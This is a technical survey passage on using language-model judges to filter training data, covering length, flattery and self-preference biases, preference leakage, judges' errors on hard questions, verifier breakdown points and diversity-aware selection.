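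Judge models also favour flattery. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a model rewrite responses to add flattery and then rewrite them again to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other because comparing a rewrite with the original would also have measured the effects of rewriting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The judges also favoured vague, wide-ranging answers more than people did. Reward models and people both strongly preferred lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of pairs.

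Current models still tend to rank longer answers higher. In Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question. A doubling in answer length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. The study did not control for content, so some of the longer answers were probably better.

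### Why more comparisons can't measure length bias

The obvious correction is to estimate how much a judge likes length and subtract it. This means adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ( q(A) − q(B) + c · [x(A) − x(B)] )

where q is a response's quality, x is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, and c is the judge's preference for length. (The full model also has a term for position bias.)

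Adding 1 to the quality of every long response and subtracting 1 from c, the judge's bonus for length, leaves every probability unchanged. The verdicts are therefore equally consistent with long responses being better and with the judge favouring length. Xu and colleagues confirmed that collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c. A program that reports a value for c relies on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated.

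The correction worked well where that assumption held. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, it raised the share of the five best answers found from 50% to 82%. On Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked detailed responses higher, the same correction lowered the share of the top two responses found from 58% to 52%.

Matched pairs avoid the problem. If A and B have the same content, q(A) and q(B) cancel, and once the developer averages over both orders, only c is left. A judge that picks the longer version 73% of the time has a c of about 1. The test needs no human labels, only a model to write the second version and someone to check that the content is the same. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 114 comparisons are enough to detect a 65% preference reliably. By the same method, detecting the 60% preference in the earlier example would take about 260.

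A developer who already has labelled pairs can use a simpler measure of length bias from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026). This measure is the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is 90% accurate in the first case and 70% accurate in the second has a length bias of 20 points.

### Correcting for length and style

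The easiest way to control length is to filter long and short responses separately. In the earlier example, keeping the top half of each group would leave long responses at 50% of the data. But if the long responses really are better, this throws away some good ones.

A few trusted labels can show whether to apply the correction. Xu and colleagues applied it only if the corrected ranking agreed with a small labelled sample at least as well as the uncorrected ranking did. With 40 labelled comparisons, they applied it in 59% of the cases where it would help and in none where it would hurt. The labels can come from people or a strong judge. Labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14 per set of 30 answers, ten times as much as the cheap judge's verdicts.

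A program can strip the markdown from a response before the judge sees it, which takes almost no computation, and the developer can still train on the formatted original. Soumik recommends removing formatting differences but did not measure how much this helps. Asking the judge to reason step by step lowered the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, which still leaves a large bias. None of the prompts reduced length bias in every judge.

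A developer who trains a reward model can also change its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected response was the one that had been made flattering, padded or otherwise altered. The reward models then disagreed with people in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%, and their RewardBench scores stayed about the same. This method requires new rewritten pairs for each bias and another round of training.

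### Do judges prefer their own text because it is better?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles without telling them who wrote each one. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both compare a GPT-4 summary with a GPT-3.5 one and judge quality in the same way, the probabilities that each gives to its own summary should add up to 1. The sum was greater than 1 for every pair of models.

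GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, the models' preference for it changed in proportion to how well they recognised it. The researchers did not consider this proof that recognition causes the preference.

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the self-preference in capable models was justified. But judges also favoured their own wrong answers, especially on tasks they were bad at.

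Even a preference for one's own wrong answer may have nothing to do with authorship. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may simply be unable to assess the answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore swapped the judge's wrong answer for another model's wrong answer and asked again:

self-preference = P(chooses its own wrong answer) − P(chooses another model's wrong answer)

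On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5%, but the difference was only 0.3 points. The figures for Qwen2.5 72B were 62.0% and 19.3 points. Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Wrong answers get through the filter whether the judge favours its own answers or can't solve the problem, but the cause affects the remedy. A judge from another family won't help if it is equally unable to solve the problem.

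For open-ended tasks, human ratings can replace correct answers. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) fitted a regression that predicts a judge's score from the human score, with one term for the judge's own responses and another for those of related models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored both kinds higher than the human ratings predicted. Llama 3 8B scored its own responses lower than predicted.

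### Comparing judges on the same text

Human ratings are expensive, and comparing several judges gives much of the same information. The comparison has to be between judges, not between candidates. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open model families compare responses from all four, using a different model from each family to write the responses. This table shows the average support each family's responses got, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5:

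| Responses from | Same-family judge | Average of the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

The table shows that Qwen and Yi were about equally biased towards their own families. A more natural measure, how much more a judge supports its own family than the others, makes Qwen look heavily biased (0.160) and Yi unbiased (−0.004), but only because Qwen wrote the best responses and Yi the worst. Human labels for some of the pairs did not reduce the bias.

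Familiarity explains part of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. The judges assigned each token about twice as much probability in that text as in other text. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

Ansari and colleagues made a similar comparison with current models and found a large effect. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen's answers usually ranked near the bottom, so counting how often it voted for itself would have missed its bias. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have been right to rank their own higher.

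Changing the judge's instructions made little difference. Without a rubric, the average was 1.26 places. Showing the judges which model had written each answer lowered the average slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same questions. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling an item as the judge's own work raised its score, whoever had produced it. Those judges assessed sets of story constraints, which have no writing style, and their self-preference disappeared without labels. It makes sense to hide authorship, since doing so is easy, but the style of a normal response will still partly reveal it.

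The more effective remedy is to use a judge from a model family that wrote none of the candidates. If no such judge is available, the biases largely cancel out in a panel with one judge from each candidate's family, though this requires one call per judge. Awuni and colleagues found that panels with a different mix of families gave different results from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

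### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on data that a related model generated. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small base model, called a student, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two chat benchmarks.

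For each student, the team compared the win rate from its own teacher with the average of the rates from the two teachers in question:

leakage = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

The published score averages this over both students. It was 23.6% for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. If the average win rate is 50%, a score of 23.6% means a student wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does.

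The team tested three kinds of relationship between the model that wrote the data and the judge:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance: the data's author had itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

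The score was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but this does not rule out bias. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it does not detect a bias towards a style that both favour.

These figures come from students that imitated a teacher's answers. In another experiment, the large models only chose the better response in each pair, and the students trained on those choices with DPO. This setup is much closer to data selection with a judge. Its leakage score was 5.2%. The bias is likely to be smaller when a related model selects the data than when it writes it, although this was one experiment with one pair of models.

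Leakage rose steadily with the share of the training data that came from the related model, with no safe threshold. DeShong and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in dental coaching models trained on data written by Claude Sonnet 5. They checked whether Claude's scores diverged from other judges' as the models trained on more of that data, and detected no such bias.

Asking the judges whether they recognise their students does not work as a test, because they guessed about as well as chance. The students had clearly picked up recognisable habits, though, since a small classifier could tell which of the three teachers had trained a student 82.4% of the time.

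### Rewriting and calibration

If the bias comes from style, rewriting every response in a common style should reduce it. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B remove each response's distinctive style while keeping its meaning. The leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT-4o and Gemini students, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for the Llama and Gemini ones. Changing only the wording helped less. Rewriting takes one extra model call per response and may introduce or hide a mistake.

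Rewriting did not help in their second test, which used comparisons that people had already labelled. GPT-4 was the judge, and one response in each pair came from a model trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna. The team took the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly chose that response and subtracted the rate at which it wrongly rejected it.

| Method | Difference between the two error rates (points) |
|---|---|
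| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge in the prompt | 18.3 |
| Paraphrasing the responses | 18.7 |
| Reasoning step by step | 15.6 |
| Adjusting scores using a held-out set | 7.3 |

Only the last method made a large difference. It requires a separate set of examples to estimate the bias, and the developer has to repeat the estimate after changing the judge.

### Selecting and evaluating with the same family

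The usual comparison with a model trained on a random sample can miss these biases. In the example with the 60% filter, the model trained on the selected data writes long responses 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained on the random sample. If the same judge evaluates them, they pass 52% and 50% of the time, so selection appears to have worked. But the judge is favouring the same feature that its filtering made more common in the selected data. Testing on new prompts doesn't help, because the judge's preference applies to those as well.

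These biases can easily be larger than the improvement a developer hopes to measure. The average family effect in Awuni and colleagues' study was 6.7 points, while the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of one AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard was 1.09 points. The gains measured for UltraFeedback and Starling with GPT-4 as the judge could also reflect such biases.

The evaluating judge should therefore come from a family that neither wrote nor selected the training data. This costs nothing extra if the developer was already going to pay for an evaluation. But using a different family removes only the biases that the families don't share, and judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all strongly preferred markdown. When a program can check the answers, using its results instead of a judge's avoids these biases.

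For everything else, the developer needs people to compare a sample of the two models' responses without knowing which model wrote each one. People often disagree, so the sample has to be larger than the number of usable labels the developer needs. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained annotators labelled 400 pairs and agreed on 266.

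## When the judge cannot tell right from wrong

A judge with no preference for length or style will still select bad data if it can't tell correct responses from incorrect ones. The belief that judging is easier than writing is wrong when checking an answer takes the same knowledge as writing it.

### When checking is easier

Checking is easiest when a program can do it. Writing software that schedules a hospital's shifts might take a week, but a test can confirm in seconds that no nurse is on two wards at once. A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a precise logical language only if every step follows, and it can check the steps without the insight it took to find them.

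A judge model reading ordinary text often has no such shortcut. It can check the date of a treaty, for example, only if it already knows the date. In the Shepherd study, GPT-4 marked down a correct critique because it lacked the relevant knowledge. A long argument is hard to check because its writer can pick a method they know well, while the judge has to follow that method and check every step. Reasoning was also where GPT-4 and the students disagreed in the UltraFeedback study.

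The 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues suggested that describing a flaw can be harder than detecting it. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. The models had to critique every answer, including perfect ones, so a critique is not in itself evidence of a fault. When answers were written to mislead, people with model-written critiques found the intended flaws 50% more often.

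### Questions the judge can't answer itself

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can assess answers to questions they get wrong themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. In one, a company leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. The question is what expense the company should record for 2023. The correct answer is $7,875, which is nine months' share of the $21,000 total for 24 months. An easy mistake is to answer $3,000, the amount paid in 2023. A judge that would make this mistake is likely to approve of it in another model's response.

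The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, collected 1,200 responses from six models, and had experts mark each one right or wrong. Five of the models then acted as judges. This table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts (Cohen's kappa) when it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response:

| What GPT-4o saw | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
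|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer as the reference | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer as the reference | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Questions that a judge gets wrong are usually harder, which could explain some of the drop from 0.78 to 0.30. But giving GPT-4o the expert's answer restored most of the agreement, so the main problem was probably that it didn't know the answer. Using its own answer as the reference lowered agreement further on those questions, and doing the same didn't help any of the other four judges there. With expert answers, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without them.

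A reference helps only if it is correct. The team also edited the experts' answers to reach a wrong conclusion in the same style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, overall agreement across the judges was 0.69 with the correct references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones, because the wrong references led judges to reject correct responses. A slightly wrong reference did more harm than one taken from an unrelated question, which gave 0.50, about the same as no reference. Such errors are not rare. Of the 40 GPT-4-written references that came with the mathematics and reasoning questions, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

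All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o answered only 68.1% of the finance questions correctly. A current model would get more of them right and should judge answers to them better. But a developer of a near-frontier model wants training data for questions that models still get wrong, and judges are least reliable on those questions.

### Hard questions with known answers

*JudgeBench* is based on the idea that a model which can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, both taken from GPT-4o's repeated attempts at the same difficult question. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style gives few clues about which is correct. When GPT-4o judged the 350 pairs in 2024, it did only slightly better than guessing. It saw each pair in both orders, and an inconsistent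 choice counted as wrong.

Newer judges do far better. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges on JudgeBench and on MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences. It used one verdict per pair, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024.

| Judge | Agreed with people (MT-Bench) | Chose the correct answer (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
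| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |

The five judges predict preferences almost equally well but differ by up to 30 points at recognising correct answers. A developer who needs correct data should therefore test judges on correctness. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, so both might score differently in normal use. The newest judges probably do well because they can solve these questions, which were chosen to be at the limit of GPT-4o's ability.

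### Long arguments with one wrong step

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, give an example of a hidden error. In response to a question about the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 World Cup, a model correctly identifies the host as Qatar, wrongly gives Qatar's capital as Dubai, and concludes that the answer is Dubai. The conclusion follows from the previous step, so a judge that checks only the logic will find nothing wrong. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes the same problem in proofs, where every step after a false claim can be valid and the text still fluent.

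*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges miss such errors. Experts labelled 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral exam problems as valid or invalid. The last two columns show the purity that the formula gives from these results when half of the source's proofs are valid and when a fifth are.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Purity, half valid | Purity, a fifth valid |
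|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 26.7% | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 73% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 65% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 61% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 61.3% | 61% | 28% |

Newer models may do better, but with any of these judges, at least a quarter of the selected proofs would be invalid even if half of the source proofs were valid.

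Some correct rejections were also partly luck. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but gave adequate reasons for only 55.1%. This matters little for filtering, since the bad proof is removed either way, but an editor working from a flawed critique would repair the wrong step.

Nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted contained faulty reasoning or a missing part. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them over minor matters such as notation or a routine omission. Among the eleven models tested, those that wrote better proofs also tended to be better at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78). Proof-writing ability had a correlation of only 0.21 with overall performance as a judge, because some strong provers rejected too many valid proofs.

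One response is to check each step separately. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that has to trace every outside fact a step uses. On a small, specially chosen set, it rejected all the invalid proofs, including some that made unfamiliar false claims look rigorous. It made mistakes where the underlying model lacked knowledge of a specialised field's conventions. According to *Hard2Verify* (2025), an earlier step-checking model scored 78.3 for finding errors on an older benchmark but 37.3 on recent frontier-level problems.

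Step-by-step checking can also make a judge too strict. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 18% of valid 20-step proofs and 39% of valid 50-step ones. The selected data would then contain too large a share of short proofs.

### How good a verifier has to be

An imperfect judge can still select useful data. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) worked out how many mistakes a judge can make and still do so. They studied whether selecting among model outputs prevents model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models train on the output of other models.

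Its theorem covers a simple classifier that sorts inputs into two classes. A generator labels the training examples and gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier then keeps a share φ of the correctly labelled examples and a share ψ of the wrongly labelled ones (t and f in the purity formula). The breakdown point is

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, the trained classifier matches the best possible one if the error rate p is below p*, and predicts the opposite label every time if p is above it. This is because p is below p* exactly when more than half of the labels the verifier keeps are right, as rearranging the formula shows.

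The judge in the earlier purity example keeps 90% of good examples and 30% of bad ones, so its breakdown point is 0.75. It could work on a source with 70% wrong labels but not one with 90%. The breakdown point is 0.5 with no selection and 1 with a perfect verifier.

In real training, wrong answers to an open question may contradict one another and so affect the model less than wrong labels in a two-class problem, which all agree for a given input. But no one should expect perfect results from language data that is 51% correct. Limited data also makes results harder to predict. In one simulation with a weak verifier, a model trained on about 10,000 selected examples did better than one trained on more. The breakdown point is therefore more useful for comparing verifiers than for predicting how good a model will be. A developer can estimate it from a labelled sample before training.

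### Eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues tested the theory on a task where they could calculate every answer. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix, the numbers that describe how it stretches space. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 1%, and the model got 20.2% right.

The model then produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix. It often produced a correct answer but gave a wrong one a higher probability. At least one candidate was correct for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate with the highest probability was correct for only 19.2%.

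Next, the team generated up to ten million examples and filtered them with a verifier that had access to the true eigenvalues but was set to let through a fixed share of wrong predictions. Without filtering, a new model trained on ten million examples did worse than the model that had generated them. Perfect filtering nearly doubled accuracy. With ten million examples, the new model began to outperform the old one at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that keeps every correct prediction and just over half of the wrong ones.

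The second experiment used 307,000 news articles with professional summaries. The team trained Llama 2 7B on an eighth of them and then had it summarise all the articles. Each selector kept between an eighth and a half of these generated summaries to train a new copy of Llama 2. The team measured a summary's quality by how many words it shared with the professional one.

| Selector | Result of training on its selection |
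|---|---|
| Perfect selector, comparing with the professional summaries | The best eighth beat training on all the professional summaries |
| Llama 2, keeping the summaries it found most probable | Better than the original Llama 2 summariser |
| Llama 3, keeping the summaries it found most probable | About the same as random selection |

Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but was worse at selecting among Llama 2's summaries. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 chose examples that were easy to learn from, and that Llama 3's probabilities were less closely related to the quality of Llama 2's text. The measured breakdown points correctly predicted which model would select better, unlike the quality of the models' own summaries.

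Self-selection failed for eigenvalues and worked for summaries because the model was choosing between different things. With eigenvalues, it chose among several answers to the same question, and its probabilities held no extra information about which was right. With summaries, it chose which articles to learn from, out of a pool much larger than its original training set, so the new articles added information even though the model had written the summaries. Best-of-n selection resembles the eigenvalue case. These model selectors all used probabilities instead of written judgements, so a judge that reasons about each answer might do better.

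### References and source material

The most direct way to make up for a judge's missing knowledge is to give it a correct reference answer, which experts don't have to write from scratch. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, agreement was 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that experts had checked and 0.69 with answers that experts had written, though the margins of error overlap. Unchecked references are risky at any scale because they can contain errors, as SCRIT's known answers did.

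References also omit some correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge comparing 624 answers with references wrongly accepted only 5 but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. For 26 correct answers missing from the references, judges gave average scores of about 0.3 out of 1 when they saw only the references and 0.65 to 0.78 when they saw facts retrieved from other sources. So a developer can keep a response that matches the reference, but should look up the facts before discarding one that doesn't.

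When a response is supposed to be based on a document, the judge needs to see the document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The response said that the supplied passages didn't give enough information. A judge that saw only the response found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

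In a larger test, judges had to flag unsupported statements and leave supported ones alone. Three judges' accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of statement, was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source, where guessing gives 50%, and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Showing the judge the source made far more difference than paying 10 to 17 times as much for the judge. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text.

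A reference answer can make a judge worse when many different answers would be good. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision the judge gained from seeing the article. The judge may have treated every difference from the reference as a mistake.

The same applies to a critic whose comments guide revisions. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that saw none of the task. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, while simply telling the model to revise raised it to 87%. Showing the judge the user's request without the detailed constraints lowered the share nearly as much.

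### Asking again, or asking another judge

Kong and colleagues built a stricter verifier by training a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations and some repaired proofs. The verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. On 94 held-out proofs, requiring eight acceptances instead of one reduced the share of invalid proofs accepted from 23.0% to 15.0%, and the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%.

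That is a good tradeoff, but it also shows that the eight checks mostly miss the same invalid proofs. If their mistakes were independent, fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000 would pass all eight.

Different judges share mistakes too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, JEV made 84 errors with high confidence, and the median score from three language models matched JEV's wrong answer in 82 of them. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on how agents use software tools, a panel of six did no better than its best member. A panel can cancel out errors specific to one judge, but not errors caused by information that all its members lack.

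Human labels can correct a judge's average error. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, such a correction can at most halve the number of true labels needed to measure the model's performance. The proof does not cover correcting individual training examples, which is presumably at least as hard.

### Tests, proof checkers and narrower questions

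Programs can check answers without relying on a judge model's knowledge, but they also make mistakes. Code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question. If the translation left out a condition, a valid proof may answer a different question. Programs can also reject correct answers. JudgeBench reports that its automatic checker marked some correct solutions wrong because of their formatting, so it also used GPT-4o-mini to check solutions and dropped the cases where the two disagreed.

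A specific question may help when only a model can do the check. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had judges rate explanations of why a request had failed. Some requests had failed for several reasons, so an explanation could give a true reason even though removing it wouldn't change the decision. When asked whether the reasons were correct, three judges each gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. The ratings hardly separated useful explanations, which would lead to a successful request, from useless ones. GPT-6 Luna scored a useful explanation above a useless one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

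The judges also rated whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would get the request allowed. On that question, Luna's figure was 97%, and Gemma-4-31B's rose from 57% to 92%. Qwen3.8-27B's rose only from 56% to 67%, so a better question doesn't make up for every weakness in a judge. A developer selecting troubleshooting answers could similarly ask whether following the steps would fix the user's problem, instead of whether the answer is correct.

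### Limiting what a judge can overrule

A judge model should abstain when it can't answer the question itself. Krumdick and colleagues let their experts answer "not sure" and excluded the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict, but the judges had to choose between correct and incorrect. Abstentions are easy to handle in data selection, because the developer can drop the example or send it to a person. One possible test is to have the judge answer the question several times without seeing the response, and abstain if its answers differ. This test misses questions that the judge gets wrong the same way each time, and dropping every uncertain example would remove many of the hardest ones.

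Zhang and colleagues restricted their judge in another way. Each question had several candidate answers, and the system chose the most common one by default. For questions about documents, the judge could replace this default only if its own choice appeared word for word in the retrieved text and the default didn't. If neither appeared, the system could use a newly written answer that did. For arithmetic, the system returned a newly worked answer that had passed a consistency check.

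They tested this with candidates from versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, using a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the judge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics, on questions that need facts from several documents, and on 30 more document questions used only after the rule was final.

| Method | Mathematics (500) | Documents (300) | Final test (30) |
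|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55.4 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Most common answer | 55.8 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
| Judge decides freely | 56.8 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| Judge restricted | 58.2 | 17.3 | 26.7 |

In the final test, the free judge did worse than taking the first candidate. The restricted system kept the most common answer for 22 of the 30 questions, used the judge's choice for 4, and used a new answer for the other 4. When the most common answer was correct, the system never replaced it with a wrong one.

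The final test has only 30 questions, so scores of 10.0% and 26.7% are three and eight correct answers. The restricted system could also write new answers, which the other methods could not, so the restriction doesn't explain all of its advantage. The mathematics result comes from reworking and checking the calculations, so it is weak evidence about the effect of limiting a judge. The word-for-word rule rejects correct paraphrases and accepts phrases that appear in the text but don't answer the question. Combining the team's detailed checks into a single training reward brought no clear improvement.

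Zhang and colleagues chose answers to return to users and did not train on them, but a developer could apply the same idea to training data. The default might be the answer that most samples agree on or the result of a test, and the judge could overrule it only by giving a quotation or calculation that a program can verify. The developer should record each time the judge overrules the default and check a sample of these cases by hand, counting how many right answers the judge replaced with wrong ones.

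## Faults that checking one example at a time misses

A judge can score every example correctly and still leave the developer with a bad dataset, because some faults belong to the dataset as a whole. The simplest is repetition. Suppose a dataset contains ten explanations of why ice floats, all with the same structure and nearly the same wording. Each deserves a 5, but together they teach a model little more than one would, and nine of them take up space that other examples could have filled.

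The Vendi score, which *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes in a survey of selection methods, measures this kind of repetition. The developer rates the similarity of every pair of examples from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), puts the ratings in a matrix and divides it by the number of examples. If the eigenvalues of that matrix are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

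The score is roughly the number of different examples in the set. Ten identical responses score 1, ten unrelated responses score 10, and two unrelated groups of five identical responses score 2.

### Combining quality with variety

The usual way to avoid repetition is to select examples from the highest score down, skipping any that are too similar to one already selected. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, used this rule in a method called Deita. They took 2,000 examples from Alpaca and had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt five times to make it harder and each response five times to make it better. ChatGPT then scored the six versions of each prompt or response together, because it gave most examples similar scores when scoring them separately. Two small Llama models learned to predict these scores, one for the complexity of a prompt and one for the quality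 of a response. Deita multiplies the two predictions to get the score it uses to sort the examples.

It adds an example only if its cosine similarity to the nearest example already selected is below 0.9. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. (Liu and colleagues call the 0.9 a distance, but a rule that accepted only small distances would collect near-duplicates.)

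Here is the rule applied to six invented candidates, from which the developer wants three:

| Candidate | Score | Similarity to nearest selected example | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why ice floats on a pond | 4.9 | – | Keep |
| Why ice cubes float in a drink | 4.8 | 0.96 | Skip |
| Why icebergs float | 4.7 | 0.93 | Skip |
| An email asking a landlord to fix a heater | 4.5 | 0.41 | Keep |
| Why oil floats on water | 4.4 | 0.84 | Keep |
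| Correcting a loop in a short program | 4.1 | – | Not reached |

Going by score alone, the developer would have kept three explanations of floating ice, with an average score of 4.8. The rule lowers the average to 4.6 and adds two subjects. With a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the rule would also skip the oil example and keep the program.

Liu and colleagues tested each part of the method by selecting 6,000 examples from a pool of 300,000 and training a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on them:

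| Selection method | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 |
| Variety | 6.17 |
| Quality | 6.19 |
| Complexity | 6.27 |
| All three | 6.46 |

The evidence for variety is weaker in the second pool, which had 100,000 examples and more bad ones. There the similarity rule scored 4.68 and random selection scored 4.34, but random selection from the same pool had scored 4.93 in another comparison. The apparent gain is smaller than the difference between those two random samples. With the larger pool, 3,000 selected examples did about as well as all 300,000, and scores eventually fell as the selection grew.

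Some developers apply the variety rule before the judge because embeddings take less compute than a strong judge. For *OmniEdu* (2026), a family of models for education, the developers cut one overrepresented source from 60,180 examples to 5,000 by repeatedly adding the example furthest from everything already selected. GPT-5.6 Terra then scored the remaining examples from 1 to 5 on several criteria. An example needed at least 3 on all of them and at least 4 on the most important ones, such as correctness. This order also lets the judge remove broken examples, which the variety rule sometimes selects because they are unlike the others.

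A similarity rule depends on the quality of its embeddings. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* reports that even the best language models produce highly redundant embeddings, and that compressing them first improves selection. A developer should therefore read some pairs just above and just below the threshold before trusting it. According to *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025), developers also rarely select for quality and variety together in datasets of trillions of tokens, because doing so takes too much computation.

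### Whether selection narrows the data

Selecting for quality can reduce variety, but it doesn't have to. *H-MSAE* (2026) compares selections of 50,000 examples, measuring quality with Deita's score and variety with effective rank, which, like the Vendi score, estimates how many different directions the embeddings cover. Random selection gave fairly varied examples but lower average quality. MIG, an existing method, chose better examples that were more alike. The paper's new method, which rewards quality and coverage together, scored highest on both.

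There is much less evidence about how filtering affects viewpoints. Embeddings can't reliably show whether viewpoints have been lost, because two essays on opposite sides of a question may have very similar embeddings. A judge that prefers balanced answers could remove most of the responses that argue for one side while leaving the range of topics unchanged. A developer could check for this by labeling the position of each response to some contested questions before and after filtering.

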